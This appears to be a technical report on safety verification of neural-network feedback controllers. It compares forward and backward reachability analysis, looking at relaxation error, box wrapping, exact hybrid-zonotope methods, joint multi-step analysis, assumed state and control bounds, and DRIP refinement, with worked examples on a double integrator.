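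The comparison reverses for an expanding loop, $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + w_t$. After five steps, the forward radius is 35.1 against an exact 32, and the backward radius is 0.128 against an exact 0.031. The absolute error is larger forward (3.1 against 0.097), but the relative error is larger backward (310% against 9.7%).

Mitchell's bound concerns absolute error, while the experiments of Rober and colleagues report relative error, computed from areas. In a contracting loop, backward analysis will look alarming judged by the bound alone and may look excellent judged by the experiments alone. For a safety proof, the error matters only if it closes the gap between the computed set and the set it must avoid. Tracing that gap back through the loop stretches it 32-fold, as it does the error. With the same slack in both directions, the forward and backward safety tests give the same result.

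Albool and Shoukry also saw this disagreement in practice when they merged up to 20 steps of a simulated robot's control loop into a single network and compared its output with that of the original loop. The two differed by as much as 0.021, but the states had reached sizes of $10^6$, so the relative difference was only $2 \times 10^{-8}$. They attributed the difference to floating-point error amplified by the loop, but did not test this explanation further.

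Relative error is less reassuring when a loop has several state variables that contract at different rates. The backward set then stretches much further in some directions than in others, and an error that is small compared with the set's length can be larger than its width.

### Larger sets loosen the relaxation

Like the one-step comparison with the braking rule, the scalar example makes backward analysis look better than it is, because it gives both analyses the same slack. A single ReLU neuron shows how fast the slack can grow with the relaxation domain. If its input ranges from $-r$ to $r$, the tightest affine upper bound on its output is the line from $(-r, 0)$ to $(r, r)$. At an input of zero, this line is $r/2$ above the true output, so doubling the range doubles the gap.

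Suppose, then, that the slack in the invented loop is a tenth of the radius of the relaxation domain. Forward, the domain is the current set, so the radius shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per step instead of 0.5. After five steps it is 0.078, or 2.5 times the exact radius. Backward, the domain has to contain the set that the step is trying to compute. In the best case it is exactly that set, and its radius $r'$ satisfies

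$$r' = 2\,(r + 0.1\,r'), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r' = 2.5\,r.$$

After five backward steps, the enclosure has a radius of 97.7, about 3.05 times the exact radius. The backward relative error no longer levels off. The ratio of the enclosure's radius to the exact radius grows by 25% per step, compared with 20% per step for forward reachability.

The gap widens as the relaxation loosens. If the slack is half the domain's radius, the forward set keeps a constant size, while the backward equation becomes $r' = 2r + r'$ and has no finite solution. Only assumed limits on the state or the control could then keep the backward set bounded.

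This calculation leaves out a further advantage of the forward direction. A ReLU network is made up of affine pieces. Once a shrinking forward set fits inside one piece, and the verifier can confirm that no neuron switches there, the relaxation is exact and the slack disappears. A growing backward set crosses more and more pieces. I doubt this leads to a general law, though, because the size of the effect depends on how many pieces the network has where the sets lie.

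### Loops that nobody can reverse

Mitchell assumes that the system has well-behaved trajectories in reverse time, so that each state has only one past under a given input. Continuous-time systems with smooth dynamics meet this condition, but discrete-time loops may not. *Basics of Reachability Analysis*, the introduction to a software manual, notes that a discrete-time linear system with a singular matrix has unbounded backward sets.

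For a neural feedback loop, the consequences depend on why the reverse motion fails.

Saturation, where the control hits its limit and stops responding to the state, weakens Mitchell's argument. Another invented loop shows this: $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, with the control $u_t = -0.5\,x_t$ limited to between −1 and 1. For states between −2 and 2, this is the halving loop again. Further out, the control can move the state by only 1, so it no longer produces a contraction for the backward computation to reverse. Starting from a target of radius 1, the exact backward radii are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 instead of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With a slack of 0.1, the enclosure reaches 6.5 after five steps, so its absolute error is 0.5 instead of 6.2.

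The double integrator behaves similarly. While the control is stuck at a limit, the loop's matrix is just $A$, which preserves area. Over $n$ backward steps, a velocity error adds $n$ times its own size to the position error, so the error grows linearly rather than exponentially.

The other case is a controller that sends many states to one. If the control in the last example becomes $u_t = -x_t$, again limited to between −1 and 1, every state from −1 to 1 goes to zero in one step. Errors inside that interval therefore vanish in forward analysis. In backward analysis, a target from 0.05 to 1 has exact predecessors from 1.05 to 2. With a slack of 0.1, the verifier must include end states from −0.05 to 1.1. Because that range contains zero, the computed set includes every state that leads to zero and runs from −1.05 to 2.1. The slack of 0.1 has moved the lower edge by 2.1. A sensitivity matrix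 cannot predict this jump, because the Jacobian between −1 and 1 is zero and has no inverse.

Some loops lie between these extremes. They fold the state space, so some states have two separate predecessors. *Transition from mode-locked periodic orbit to chaos in a 2D piecewise smooth non-invertible map* (2008) gives a simple test for a continuous map of the plane made of two affine pieces. The map has no inverse if the determinants of the pieces have opposite signs or if either determinant is zero.

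The test can be applied to the double integrator. With the control $u = -(k_p\,p + k_v\,v)$, the determinant of the closed loop is $1 - k_v + 0.5\,k_p$, which is 0.2 for a position gain of 0.4 and a velocity gain of 1.0. With the position gain still at 0.4, the determinant falls to zero at a velocity gain of 1.2 and is negative above that, while in the saturated region it remains 1. A slightly higher velocity gain is therefore enough to fold the plane where the control reaches its limit. A target may then have predecessors in two places, and a single backward box has to include the space between them.

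Learned maps fold in practice. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) describes a network trained to approximate one time step of the Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction. For some states on the oscillation's path, the network has two preimages besides the physically meaningful one.

Backward reachable sets can still be calculated exactly. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) works through a ReLU network one affine piece at a time. In each piece, the states that lead into a target polyhedron satisfy a list of linear inequalities, which can be written down without an inverse. The forward image is harder to calculate, because in the paper's 2022 version a piece with a singular matrix requires an extra projection step. The difficulty with the exact method is the amount of computation, since covering $T$ steps means analysing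 $T$ copies of the network joined end to end, with $T$ times as many neurons. When that is too much computation, verifiers have to approximate, which introduces the errors described above.

### Wrapping in both directions

Mitchell expected contraction to eliminate forward over-approximation errors. It does eliminate an error in a single trajectory, but not always the error in a box over-approximation.

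Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives a counterexample from signal processing. A filter with two state variables settles near 14, and its matrix $M$ has a spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) of about 0.95, so it contracts. Yet interval arithmetic gives its output a width of 0.1 at the first iterate, 117 at the tenth and over 320,000 at the twentieth. The box widths follow $|M|$, the matrix of absolute values of $M$'s entries, because interval arithmetic does not account for cancellation between contributions. The spectral radius of $|M|$ is about 2.2, so the widths grow even though the filter contracts.

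In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) state when this loss does not occur. They study networks that read long sequences, but the mathematics is the same. For known matrices, repeated boxing loses nothing if the product of the absolute-value matrices always equals the absolute value of the product. Diagonal matrices and matrices without negative entries meet this condition. Stabilising feedback tends to introduce negative entries because it pushes against the state.

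The double integrator shows what happens in each direction. As a linear stand-in for the network, take the control $u = -(0.4\,p + 1.0\,v)$. The closed loop is then $x_{t+1} = M x_t$ with

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0.8 & 0.5 \\ -0.4 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \det M = 0.2, \qquad M^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -2.5 \\ 2 & 4 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $M$ have absolute value 0.45, so the loop contracts, and the true area of any set shrinks fivefold at every step. This example has no relaxation error. Both analyses start from a square of half-width 1 and draw an upright box after each step.

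| Steps | Forward box area | True area | Ratio | Backward box area | True area | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 60 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.58 | 0.16 | 16 | 1,740 | 100 | 17 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.032 | 78 | 42,340 | 500 | 85 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.0064 | 391 | 1,064,340 | 2,500 | 426 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.00128 | 1,953 | 26,579,340 | 12,500 | 2,126 |

The forward boxes stop shrinking almost at once and settle at half-widths of 1.25 and 0.5, because $|M|$ has a spectral radius of exactly 1. Each side of the backward boxes soon grows about fivefold per step, because $|M^{-1}|$ has a spectral radius of 5. Both results are poor in absolute terms, and the backward one is much worse, but the ratio of box area to true area grows about fivefold per step in both directions.

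Part of that ratio is unavoidable because the true set has become thin and slanted, so no upright box fits it well. Comparing each final box with the tightest upright box around the true set removes this part. By this measure, the forward box is 206 times too large and the backward box is 237 times too large.

The match between the directions holds for every invertible two-by-two matrix. Write

$$|M| = \begin{bmatrix} |a| & |b| \\ |c| & |d| \end{bmatrix}, \qquad |M^{-1}| = \frac{1}{|\det M|}\begin{bmatrix} |d| & |b| \\ |c| & |a| \end{bmatrix}.$$

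Apart from the factor in front, the second matrix is the first with its diagonal entries exchanged, which leaves the trace and determinant, and so the eigenvalues, unchanged. If $\rho$ is the spectral radius of $|M|$, then that of $|M^{-1}|$ is $\rho / |\det M|$. In the long run, each forward step multiplies the box's area by $\rho^2$ and the true area by $|\det M|$, so the ratio of box area to true area grows by a factor of $\rho^2 / |\det M|$ per step. Each backward step multiplies the box's area by $\rho^2 / |\det M|^2$ and the true area by $1 / |\det M|$, so the ratio grows by the same factor.

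Backward boxes also become loose on the real double integrator network, though by much less than in this example. Rober and colleagues compared the area of each computed box with that of the tightest box around simulated samples of the true backprojection set. At the last step, their simplest algorithm had a relative error of 24.5, meaning its box had 25.5 times the area of the tightest one. Two refined versions, which require states to pass through the whole chain of earlier enclosures, reduced the error to 4.68 and 2.97.

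Some error remained even when Rober and colleagues split the backreachable set into a 100 by 100 grid, which leaves very little slack in the network's relaxation. They traced the remaining error to the boxes that enclose the true sets. They found points that can reach the target by stepping through each computed box but not through the true set inside it. This is the same wrapping effect that occurs in forward reachability.

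With three or more state variables, the tie between the directions can break. Take the matrix

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

No entry of $M$ is negative, so each forward box is the tightest possible one around the true set. The inverse does have negative entries, and each side of the backward box grows by half at every step. Starting from a cube of half-width 1, five backward steps give a half-width of 7.6, where 1.34 would have been enough. If the loop's matrix is $M^{-1}$ instead, the backward boxes are tight and the forward boxes grow by these same amounts.

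## The case that the multi-step method matters more than the direction

In the two-variable example, drawing a box around the set after every step inflated the forward and backward sets at the same long-run rate. Reversing the analysis did not help because the boxes caused the inflation. On the third view, this is typical, and changing how a verifier carries a set from one step to the next usually helps more than changing the direction of the analysis.

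### Exact chains give both directions the same verdict

The following derivation is this report's own. With exact reachable sets, the forward and backward safety tests always agree. They also agree with approximate sets if both directions approximate each step in the same way and add no other error.

Let $F_k(x)$ be the set of states that the verifier considers possible one step after the loop is in state $x$ at step $k$. For a linear plant with a relaxed network,

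$$F_k(x) = \{\, Ax + Bu + c : \Phi_k x + \beta_k \le u \le \Psi_k x + \alpha_k \,\}.$$

A sequence $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N$ is a chain if it starts in the initial set $X_0$, ends in the unsafe set $X_T$ and satisfies $x_{k+1} \in F_k(x_k)$ at every step. A chain is a path to the unsafe set that the verifier cannot rule out.

Forward analysis starts with $X_0$ and repeatedly collects every successor that $F_k$ allows. A state belongs to the final set if and only if some sequence of allowed steps leads to it from $X_0$, so the final set meets $X_T$ exactly when a chain exists. Backward analysis starts with $B_N = X_T$ and computes

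$$B_k = \{\, x : F_k(x) \cap B_{k+1} \neq \emptyset \,\}.$$

A state belongs to $B_0$ if and only if some sequence of allowed steps leads from it to $X_T$, so $B_0$ intersects $X_0$ exactly when such a sequence starts in $X_0$. The forward and backward tests therefore check the same condition, as would an analysis that worked from both ends and compared the two sets halfway.

The halving loop $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t$, with $|w_t| \le 0.1$, makes a convenient check, because intervals describe its sets exactly. Let the initial interval have centre 8 and radius 1, let the unsafe interval have centre $c$ and radius $r$, and ask whether the loop can be in the unsafe interval after exactly three steps. Going forward, the centre moves from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, while the radius shrinks from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Two intervals are disjoint when their centres lie further apart than the sum of their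 radii, so forward analysis certifies safety when

$$|1 - c| > 0.3 + r.$$

Going backward, each step doubles the centre, doubles the radius and adds 0.2 to it. After three steps the centre is $8c$ and the radius is $8r + 1.4$. Backward analysis certifies safety when

$$|8 - 8c| > 1 + 8r + 1.4,$$

and dividing by 8 gives the forward condition again. The backward interval is far wider, yet it certifies exactly the same targets.

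The result holds for a fixed number of steps. It does not cover the stopping rule of Rober and colleagues, which derives a certificate for every horizon from one backward step.

### How the directions come apart

If forward and backward reachability answer the same question, any difference between their verdicts must come from something the derivation left out. The two possible sources are the enclosures the verifier computes at intermediate steps and the regions over which it relaxes the network.

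An enclosure adds states that no chain passes through. The forward and backward boxes surround different sets, so they add different states. Even if a forward analysis of the ground robot carried a precise description of the network through all nine steps, it could still fail if it drew one box around the set to be checked at each step, because some of those boxes would span the obstacle. Checking directly whether a chain exists requires no such box.

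The relaxation domain matters because it determines $F_k$ itself. Suppose that the slack in the halving loop is no longer fixed at 0.1 but is a tenth of the radius of the relaxation domain. As calculated earlier, each forward step then multiplies the radius by 0.6, and each backward step multiplies it by 2.5 at best. After three steps the forward interval has radius 0.216, and the backward one has radius $15.6\,r$. The initial interval is still 7 to 9, and the loop is in fact safe from both of these targets:

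| Unsafe interval | Forward analysis | Backward analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 to 1.30 | inconclusive | certifies safety |
| 1.25 to 1.60 | certifies safety | inconclusive |

Forward slack scales with the initial set and backward slack scales with the target, so the direction that starts from the smaller set has an advantage. In this loop, backward has the advantage when the target radius is below about 0.095. The true forward set has a radius of 0.125 by the end, so the comparison of sizes has to account for how much the loop shrinks sets. This makes the small-target argument precise, and it is the best reason I can find to think direction still matters once the enclosures are removed. A real backward analysis would do somewhat worse than the table suggests, because it has to relax the network over the whole backreachable box.

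### Restarting from a box or carrying the constraints

Concrete analysis loses information each time it encloses a set of states in a box. In forward analysis, the next step starts from the whole box, including states that no trajectory visits. In backward analysis, the next step looks for states that lead anywhere into the latest box, including parts from which the loop never reaches the target. Rober and colleagues point out that a box can fit tightly around the states that lead into the previous box and still be a poor estimate of the states that end in the target.

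A symbolic analysis counts a state in a bad corner only if the state is part of a complete chain. A hybrid-symbolic analysis applies this requirement over a few steps at a time.

The table compares the options on the two-variable loop from the previous section, where the control is $u = -(0.4\,p + 1.0\,v)$ and there is no relaxation error. Both analyses start from a square of half-width 1 and run for six steps. Each entry is the area of the final box divided by the area of the tightest upright box around the true set.

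| When the verifier draws a box | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 3,747 | 4,508 |
| After every second step | 627 | 719 |
| After every third step | 116 | 129 |
| Only after the sixth step | 1 | 1 |

Changing direction alters the result by 11% to 20%, while drawing a box every third step instead of every step improves it more than thirtyfold in either direction. In the three-variable example, where the backward boxes grew and the forward ones did not, analyzing all five steps jointly also reduces the half-width from 7.6 to the tight value of 1.34.

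Analysing several steps jointly requires solving a larger optimisation problem. A linear program that covers $n$ steps has about $n$ times as many variables as one that covers a single step, which solvers handle well. Mixed-integer programs are harder, because every ReLU whose input could have either sign needs a variable that is 0 or 1, and every extra step adds another copy of the network. With ten such neurons, there are at most $2^{10}$ (about a thousand) combinations at each step of a concrete analysis, but up to $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) in a joint analysis over five steps. Solvers avoid checking most of these, but the worst case is why hybrid methods exist. On the nonlinear robot, Rober and colleagues ran one symbolic computation after every third concrete set.

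### Three backward algorithms on the double integrator

In the cleanest published test of the third view, Rober and colleagues kept the direction fixed. They ran three backward algorithms for five steps on the same double integrator, with the same network and target.

BReach-LP is concrete. It repeats the three-stage backward step described earlier, with the latest backprojection box as its target.

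HyBReach-LP also relaxes the network over the backreachable box, but its linear programs constrain the whole sequence of states. The sequence must pass through the earlier boxes, under controls that the relaxations allow, and end in the target.

ReBReach-LP runs BReach-LP first, then makes a second pass with the same kind of sequence constraints. The second pass relaxes the network over the backprojection boxes already found, which are smaller than the backreachable ones. For two state variables and five steps, BReach-LP and HyBReach-LP each solve 20 linear programs per piece of the partition. ReBReach-LP solves 36, because the second pass revisits every step except the first.

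The error is again the computed box's excess area, relative to the tightest upright box around samples of the true set. It therefore counts only the excess that a better algorithm could remove, not the mismatch between the true set's shape and a box.

| Algorithm | Final error | Original run time | Run time with faster handling of the linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 24.5 | 1.54 s | 0.86 s |
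| HyBReach-LP | 4.68 | 2.24 s | 0.84 s |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.97 | 3.41 s | 1.43 s |

HyBReach-LP differs from BReach-LP almost only in its multi-step method, and its error is 81% lower. With the faster code, the change adds no measurable running time. ReBReach-LP reduces the error further, mainly because its relaxation domains are smaller. The group's earlier paper gives slightly different errors for this network, 21.96 for BReach-LP and 2.74 for ReBReach-LP, but the reduction from the first to the second is 88% in both papers.

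Splitting the backreachable set more finely reduces error only up to a point. In about two seconds, guided partitioning reached the lowest error the method can achieve, while a uniform 12 by 12 grid had not reached it after five. That error remains even with a 100 by 100 grid, where a path can still pass through every computed box without staying in the true sets.

The algorithm requires a complete sequence of states, but a stray path can still meet that requirement if it uses a control somewhere that the network would not output. A sequence that followed the actual network at every step and ended in the target would, by definition, start in the true backprojection set. The published algorithm allows stray paths because its fine grid tightens the relaxation only at the step being computed. For all the steps after it, the algorithm reuses one pair of affine bounds per box. Each of those boxes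 is larger than the true set, so its bounds are looser than they need to be. The boxes therefore still add error to a symbolic analysis, because they are the domains over which the network is relaxed. Rober and colleagues suggest shapes that fit the true sets more closely, and DRIP's slanted faces are one attempt at this.

### Backward sets without approximation error

A verifier can also avoid error growth by storing the exact set. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) does this for linear plants with ReLU controllers.

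A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of line segments, called generators, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. It is always convex and symmetric. A hybrid zonotope adds generators whose factors must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations that tie the factors together:

$$Z = \{\, G^c \xi^c + G^b \xi^b + c \;:\; A^c \xi^c + A^b \xi^b = b \,\},$$

where every entry of $\xi^c$ lies between −1 and 1 and every entry of $\xi^b$ equals −1 or 1. Each choice of the binary factors selects one convex piece, so a single hybrid zonotope can describe a union of many pieces, including a horseshoe or several separate islands.

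A ReLU's graph over an interval consists of two line segments, one flat and one rising, so a binary factor can represent it exactly by selecting between them. Zhang and colleagues build the graph of the whole network layer by layer, as the set of all pairs $(x, \pi(x))$ with $x$ in the operating region. One backward step keeps the pairs for which $Ax + B\pi(x)$ lies in the target, then discards the control from each pair. The step doesn't require inverting the network, relaxing it, or using a box approximation. Repeating it gives the exact backward reachable set for any number of steps.

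The set's description grows with each backward step because each step adds another copy of the network's graph. In the double-integrator example, the controller has 15 hidden neurons, and two more ReLUs are needed to clip its output to between −1 and 1. Each step therefore adds 17 binary generators, along with 70 continuous generators and 53 equations. After five steps, the set has 85 binary generators, 352 continuous generators and 265 equations. The description grows linearly with the number of steps, but 85 binary factors allow the set to have up to $2^{85}$ pieces.

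Describing all five sets took 0.0452 seconds. That figure makes the method look slightly faster than it is, because a description is of little use until it is checked against the initial set. The check solves a mixed-integer program for each step to determine whether any state lies in both sets, and the five programs took 0.639 seconds. The result is always conclusive, since the loop is unsafe if such a state exists and safe for five steps if none does.

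Zhang and colleagues ran BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP on the same problem. These took 1.23 and 11.7 seconds, and both wrongly flagged the loop as unsafe. The times are a rough guide at best, since the exact method ran in MATLAB with a commercial solver and the other two ran in Python with default settings. The verdicts are more telling. All three algorithms worked backward from the same target, and only the one without approximation error could certify the loop. (The controller has hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, so the results do not line up with the errors of 24.5 and 2.97 above.)

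A second example, a robot with two positions and two velocities, took about as long, with 0.0116 seconds for the sets and 0.745 seconds for the checks. Both examples have small networks and short horizons, so they provide little evidence about larger networks or longer horizons. For harder cases, the paper suggests letting the binary factors take any value between −1 and 1, which turns the checks into linear programs but reintroduces approximation error. Nonlinear plants also reintroduce it, because the method then needs piecewise-linear bounds on the dynamics.

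Zhang and Xu (2023) had already computed exact sets in the forward direction in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, where they also derived a necessary and sufficient condition for safety. The size of their network description grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and the backward paper reduced this to linear growth. On a linear plant, the exact forward and backward tests always give the same result, so the choice between them depends only on computing time.

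### Joint analysis in the forward direction

Forward verification involves the same trade-off. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) compares recursive analysis, which computes one step at a time, with one-shot analysis, which treats the unrolled system as a single large network. It proves that one-shot analysis can significantly reduce compounding errors for a general class of verifiers that bound a network layer by layer, and demonstrates this on a cart-pole system.

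They started from the observation that some verifiers give looser bounds in one shot than recursively. This is consistent with the derivation above, where carrying constraints exactly can never do worse than boxing them, because a layer-by-layer verifier does not carry them exactly. It replaces each neuron with one pair of affine bounds and multiplies these through all the later layers. Bounds that work well for one step can give loose results when combined over several.

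In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) introduced OvertPoly, a forward verifier that succeeds *OVERT*. It encloses nonlinear dynamics in piecewise-linear surfaces and encodes both the dynamics and the network as mixed-integer programs. It can analyse one step at a time or $k$ steps jointly. One step at a time was enough on three of the four main benchmarks (a pendulum, a car that follows another car, and a cart with a rotating actuator). On the fourth, a car that has to steer into a small goal region within 50 steps, they used five joint analyses of ten steps each.

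They then increased $k$ from 1 to 20 on a model of an aircraft's orientation with six state variables. The older OVERTVerify, which encodes the dynamics more precisely, exceeded a three-hour limit at $k = 3$. OvertPoly was still under the limit at $k = 20$, but by then its sets were several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's. A looser description of each step makes a longer joint analysis feasible, but on this benchmark it greatly reduced precision.

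*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) makes a similar compromise for controllers that steer from camera images. Its verifier divides the state space into rectangular cells, analyses $m$ steps jointly from each occupied cell, and restarts from the cells that the result touches. The joint computation alone gives reachable sets only at multiples of $m$, so a safety proof needs further computation for the steps in between.

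*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, the newest of these tools, which uses joint analysis only when step-by-step analysis fails the safety check. By default, CLIPPER works forward and encloses the reachable states in a box after every step. If a box fails the check, CLIPPER recomputes it by expressing its bounds as affine functions of the initial state and the disturbances, which preserves the links between steps and between state variables. If the result is still too loose, CLIPPER splits an intermediate set or fixes whether a neuron is active, and analyzes each case separately. It solved 10 of the 12 instances in a 2025 competition suite, more than any other tool in the comparison.

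The steering car appears in that suite as well, and its results show how far forward methods differ among themselves:

| Forward tool | Time to certify the steering car |
|---|---|
| OVERTVerify | 16,348 s |
| OvertPoly | 3,941 s |
| CLIPPER | 79 s |
| CORA | 13 s |
| immrax, CROWN-Reach | inconclusive |

The two slowest times match those in the 2025 paper, so they may come from a different computer, but hardware would not explain a thousandfold difference. CORA represents sets as zonotopes, while CLIPPER uses boxes. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA does better here because the set rotates as the car turns, which adds wrapping error when the set is enclosed in boxes. CORA had crashed on the same car benchmark in the 2025 comparison. The suite has no backward runs to compare with these, so it shows that the method matters a great deal, but not that direction matters little.

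CLIPPER's joint analysis still depends on the boxes it is meant to improve. To relax the network and the dynamics at step 30, it first needs a region that contains every state the loop could be in at that step, which it gets from a quick concrete pass. If that region is too large, the relaxations are loose however carefully the tool links the steps. A forward pass builds these regions from the initial set, while the backward methods of Rober and colleagues have to build them from the target and from assumed limits on the control and the state.

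## How far backward results depend on assumed state and control bounds

A forward analysis relaxes the network over a known set of states. A backward analysis needs affine bounds that hold at every state leading into the target before it has found those states, so it has to assume a region containing them. Rober and colleagues first derived this region from the control limits $U$ alone. Their longer paper added the operating region $X$, which the user supplies and which must contain all possible previous states.

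### Why the double integrator needs a limit

In the double integrator, the velocity before the last step is $v = v' - u$, where $v'$ is the velocity in the target. Eliminating the control from the position equation gives

$$p = p' - \frac{v + v'}{2}.$$

In each one-second step, the vehicle travels at the average of its starting and ending velocities. Without a control limit, it could have started at any velocity, because some control input would bring it to the ending velocity within the second. A vehicle that arrives at position 2.75 at rest could have been at −47.25 with a velocity of 100. The set of possible previous states is then an infinite slanted strip, and any box around it is unbounded in both position and velocity. Rober and colleagues say they assume $X$ because the target set contains no information about which earlier velocities are realistic.

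Limiting either the speed or the control bounds the region. For the target used earlier (positions from 2.5 to 3, velocities from −0.25 to 0.25), a maximum speed of 1 keeps the previous position within 0.875 of the target's centre, and a maximum speed of 10 keeps it within 5.375. If controls are limited to between −1 and 1 instead, the box around the region has area 5. Doubling the control limit raises the area to 13.5, and a limit of 10 raises it to 225.5.

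Control limits keep the region finite but don't stop it growing. If the relaxation is so loose that it excludes nothing, then after five steps with controls between −1 and 1, the box extends 14 units either side of the centre in position and 5.25 in velocity. Its area is 294, more than a thousand times the target's.

The control limit is also an assumption about the network. The backreachable set contains the backprojection set only if every network output lies in $U$. The last layer of these networks is linear, so their structure doesn't enforce this. Suppose the double integrator's network outputs −1.5 at position 2 and velocity 1.5. The vehicle then stops at 2.75, inside the target, but its starting velocity lies outside the assumed range of −1.25 to 1.25, so the analysis misses a state that leads to a collision. If the motor limits the control, the verifier has to include that limit in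 the network it analyses. Zhang and colleagues do this in their double-integrator example with the two extra ReLUs that clip the output.

### How one loose region produces the next

A large region loosens the relaxation, which enlarges the backprojection set, and the region for the next step has to surround that larger set. The velocity of the double integrator is enough to show this. Under the braking rule $u = -v/2$, it halves at every step. Let the target be velocities between −0.05 and 0.05, let the controls lie between −1 and 1, and let the slack in the relaxation be a tenth of the region's half-width. If the current set has half-width $r$, the next region has half-width $r + 1$, and the relaxation gives

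$$r' = 2\,\bigl(r + 0.1\,(r + 1)\bigr).$$

| Steps back | True half-width | Assumed region | Slack | Computed half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.31 | 0.131 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.88 | 0.188 | 1.88 |

At the third step the formula gives 2.14, which is larger than the region, so the analysis returns the whole region. From then on, the computed set contains every velocity from which some admissible control leads into the previous set, regardless of the network's output.

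The control limit causes most of this error. Over the true sets, the braking rule never uses a control larger than 0.2. Assuming a limit of 0.2 would have given half-widths of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.55. But the rule exceeds 0.2 at higher speeds, so an engineer could justify the smaller limit only by knowing that the dangerous speeds are low, which the analysis is meant to establish.

### What a certificate means if the system can leave the domain

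Zhang and colleagues represent the network exactly over the domain $X$, so a larger domain adds no relaxation error. Their result still depends on the domain, because the backward reachable set they compute contains only states inside $X$ at every step. The certificate therefore guarantees only that no trajectory that starts in the initial set *and stays in the domain* reaches the target within the horizon.

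The condition matters even when the vehicle starts and ends well inside the domain. Suppose the domain for the same double integrator limits speed to 1, and a vehicle starts at position 1.25 with velocity 0.4. Its network commands an acceleration of 0.8, which takes it to position 2.05 and velocity 1.2. The network then commands an acceleration of −1, which takes the vehicle into the target at position 2.75 with velocity 0.2. A two-step backward analysis misses this collision, however tight its bounds are, because the intermediate velocity of 1.2 lies outside the domain and the analysis discards every path through it.

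Assuming that the state stays in the domain $X$ may not weaken a backward result if $X$ reflects a physical limit. For nonlinear plants, Rober and colleagues take $X$ to be the physically realisable states, such as those below a vehicle's top speed, and clip the state in the dynamics so that it cannot leave $X$. They do not clip the state for linear plants, because clipping would make the dynamics nonlinear, so $X$ then depends on the engineer's judgement about which states can occur.

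An engineer can also prove the condition, most directly with a forward analysis that shows every reachable set stays inside $X$, although a forward analysis tight enough to do this may make the backward one unnecessary. Alternatively, the engineer can treat the outside of $X$ as another unsafe set. If a trajectory leaves $X$, all its states before the first exit lie inside $X$, so a backward analysis restricted to $X$ can find it. For a box with $n$ state variables, this adds $2n$ targets, one beyond each face. If none of their backprojection sets intersects the initial set, no trajectory leaves $X$ within the horizon, and the original certificate holds without the condition.

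Forward analysis also relies on assumptions about the initial set and the plant model, but it doesn't hide this kind of excursion. If the vehicle can reach a speed of 1.2, the forward set contains that speed, and the engineer can see that the vehicle has left its intended operating region.

### Refining the domain with DRIP

The DRIP algorithm of Everett and colleagues makes the result less dependent on the state bounds assumed at the start. Any over-approximation of the backprojection set contains every state in the true set, so the algorithm can use it as the relaxation domain and compute the same step again. The smaller domain gives tighter bounds and therefore a smaller set, and the refinement can be repeated.

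For one backward step, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Compute a box around the backreachable set from the control limits and the operating region, as in the earlier methods. This box is the first domain.
2. Write the target as a list of linear inequalities, $A_T x \le b_T$, one for each of its flat faces, or facets.
3. Relax the whole loop $f$ over the current domain, using those facets as the directions to bound. CROWN returns a matrix $M$ and a vector $n$ such that $Mx + n \le A_T f(x)$ for every $x$ in the domain.
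4. Keep only the states in the domain that satisfy $Mx \le b_T - n$. A state that leads into the target has $A_T f(x) \le b_T$, so it satisfies this inequality and stays in the set.
5. Use the result as the new domain and return to stage 3, for a fixed number of passes or until the set stops shrinking.

For an analysis of several steps, the result becomes the target for the next step back.

The fourth stage produces a slanted shape instead of a box and needs no linear programs, because the inequalities themselves describe the set. The braking example from the start shows the benefit. With a slack of 0.1 in the control, the four facets of the target give

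$$2.45 \le p + 0.75\,v \le 3.05, \qquad -0.7 \le v \le 0.7.$$

This parallelogram has area 0.84, compared with 2.03 for the box that the earlier method computed with the same slack. The true set has area 0.5.

The slanted shape complicates the next pass because CROWN normally takes a box as its domain. Drawing a box around the parallelogram would restore many of the states that the facets removed. DRIP instead describes each point of the polytope as a weighted average of its corners, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. It places the matrix of corners in front of the loop as an extra linear layer and treats the weights as the input. Minimising a linear function over such weights only requires finding the smallest coefficient, so the bounds are still quick to compute. A simpler variant, DRIP-HPoly, keeps the slanted sets but relaxes the loop over a box around them.

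Refinement is the most effective way to reduce the dependence on the control limit. In the velocity example, relaxing over the latest set gives $r_{\text{new}} = 2\,(0.05 + 0.1\,r_{\text{old}})$ at the first step. The half-width falls from 1.05 to 0.31, 0.16 and 0.13 and settles at 0.125, against a true value of 0.1. After three backward steps, the half-width is 0.78 with refinement, compared with 1.88 without it. The starting region also has little effect, since even one with a half-width of 100 shrinks to 0.16 in five passes.

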